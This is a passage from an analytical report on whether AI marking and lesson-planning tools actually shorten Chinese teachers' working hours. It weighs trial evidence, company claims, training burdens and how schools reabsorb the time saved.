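*AI时代的教师* (Zhao 赵, 2026), a report in the science newspaper 中国科学报, describes an English teacher at Putian No. 2 Experimental Primary School in Fujian, under the pseudonym Lin Lin. She used to spend 11 hours marking 220 essays from four classes, at three minutes an essay. Pupils often got their work back a week later, when they had forgotten what they were trying to write. AI takes ten minutes to mark a class's essays, which used to take her two hours. These figures don't quite match, since four classes at two hours each would take eight hours, but the saving is probably large either way.

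Lin used the time she saved to write personal comments, help weaker pupils sentence by sentence and set extra tasks for stronger ones. If she spends one minute on a comment for each of 220 essays, the comments take three hours and 40 minutes. Her pupils probably get better teaching, and she may prefer this work to circling spelling mistakes. Her case is a good example of higher efficiency, but it is only partial evidence that her workload fell.

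iFlytek claims similar savings for Sparklight, an assistant that helps teachers with lesson plans, assessment, messages to parents and administration. According to Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026), Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder of the company, said trial data showed a saving of four to seven hours per teacher per week. Preparation had become more than 60% more efficient, and routine administration had fallen by 60% to 80%.

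The claim is at least arithmetically possible. A teacher who becomes 60% more efficient can do the same preparation in 37.5% less time. Based on the OECD averages, that would save 2.8 hours of preparation and 1.8 to 2.4 hours of administration, or about five hours in total. But to save that much, teachers would have to use the software for nearly all of this work, whereas the English teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of their lessons. Xinhua does not report how many teachers took part, how they recorded their time or whether there was a comparison group. A company that sells the product also has an interest in the result.

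| Source | Kind of evidence | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Randomised trial with teachers' own diaries | 25 minutes a week, in one subject and two year groups |
| *Shiksha Copilot* | Comparison before and after | 2 hours a week on lesson planning |
| *ConnectED* | Comparison of average preparation times | About 3 hours or more per new lesson |
| 中国教育报 | One teacher's estimate | 5 to 6 hours a week on marking |
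| Xinhua | Company's account of its own trial | 4 to 7 hours a week |

The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different tasks and amounts of teaching. Only the smallest weekly saving comes from a study that randomly assigned teachers to work with or without AI. The evidence suggests that AI can save time on particular tasks, even after teachers spend some time checking its output, but it does not yet show that a Chinese teacher can expect to save five hours a week.

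A Chinese trial could settle much of this without waiting for exam results. A district could give marking machines to a randomly chosen half of its schools this year and to the rest next year. Teachers would record all their working time for a few ordinary weeks, including evening work and time spent scanning, checking and training. The district could then see how much marking time fell and whether teachers finished work earlier.

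### What fills the time saved

The suppliers say teachers will spend the time AI saves on other work, and do not promise shorter hours. Nie said the saved hours would go to "higher-value instructional activities". At the Changsha trade fair, staff demonstrating a marking machine told the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* that teachers could put more energy into guiding individual pupils. Teachers may welcome this change in their work, but it does not reduce their hours.

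In TALIS, teachers in Singapore reported fewer hours of teaching and marking in 2024 than in 2018. Tushara reports that their total working week still grew from 46 to 47.3 hours because of lesson planning, counselling, activities and contact with parents. AI may not have caused any of these changes, but they show that a school system can reduce marking, a task AI is good at, without shortening the working week.

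The most immediate new demand on teachers in China is the education ministry's AI training, which is meant for all of them. In October 2026 the ministry relaunched the teacher section of the national platform with an area for AI literacy. Shanghai's Fengxian district has already trained all its teachers, more than 6,000 people. Wang Lei, who heads the ministry's department for teachers, said the biggest obstacle for many was the fear of being replaced or being unable to keep up. An experienced teacher told Guangming Daily (光明日报) that learning AI from scratch was too much trouble.

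Whether training saves teachers time overall depends on how much time AI saves them. Suppose a course and practice at home take 20 hours. At the English rate of about 25 minutes a week, a teacher would need 47 teaching weeks to recover that time, which is more than a school year. At Xu's rate of five hours a week, it would take four. Good training might increase the saving, since the English teachers who knew the ChatGPT guide well and used the tool for more lessons spent less time preparing. But tools change quickly, and if teachers have to repeat the course every year, they may never recover the time at the English rate.

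Liu Jia found that teachers most readily accept AI for marking and analysing what pupils know. Training becomes much harder when it covers interactive learning environments or several AI agents working together. A district that mainly wants to reduce workload could therefore teach the simple uses first and leave the rest optional. Liu similarly suggests that long-serving teachers should first see AI ease their lesson preparation.

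Tests add to teachers' workload. The plan calls for an AI literacy standard for teachers and for including AI in teacher qualification exams and certification. New teachers will have another subject to study, though they might have to learn it anyway. For serving teachers, the added work depends largely on whether assessments lead to useful help or require them to collect more evidence. For example, collecting screenshots of AI-assisted lessons would take time but would not show whether the lessons were good.

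According to Yang Yong, the schools that count tool use in their assessments also count machine marking itself as a reduction in workload. Such a school can report success without checking how long its teachers work. Its teachers may scan a ten-question exercise that they could have marked faster by hand, because only the scan counts as use. This is close to what the central authorities warned against in 2019, when they told officials not to judge work merely by the records it leaves, and a use rate is such a record, although software collects it automatically.

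In the long run, meeting expectations of individual attention may take more of teachers' time than training or tests. Before AI, parents could hardly expect a physics teacher with 45 pupils to write a separate study plan for each one after every test. Jin Wenyang's system makes this possible, but teachers then have to review the plans as well. Once pupils and parents are used to the plans, a school will find it hard to withdraw them, even if teachers no longer have time to read them properly.

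Changing how schools assess teachers will not necessarily reduce their workload. Liu proposes counting individual guidance and emotional care in appraisals, which would encourage teachers to give their pupils the hours they save on marking. A school that adopted this proposal and also wanted a shorter working week would have to remove some other task.

AI also makes it easier to work in spare moments. One teacher in the Punjab study worked at several schools and dictated lesson plans to ChatGPT by voice message while travelling between them. This may have saved the teacher an hour at a desk in the evening, but it may also have turned the only break in the day into working time. A survey that measured only time at a desk would record a saving in either case.

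The OECD's *The demands of teaching* reports that teachers' stress is more closely linked to constant, unsupported change than to shortages of resources. This correlation does not prove that new AI tools cause stress, but it gives schools a reason to introduce even tools that work well one at a time, with support, rather than bringing in a marking machine, a lesson planner and a classroom analysis system in the same term.

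A school can protect some of the time AI saves by deciding beforehand what teachers will stop doing. If a marking machine frees three hours a week, the head teacher could cancel a weekly meeting, drop a written report that nobody reads, or let teachers leave early on two afternoons. The head could also agree not to increase the amount of homework or the number of worksheet versions for a year. These measures don't require better AI, but without something like them, teachers have little reason to expect to keep the hours saved.
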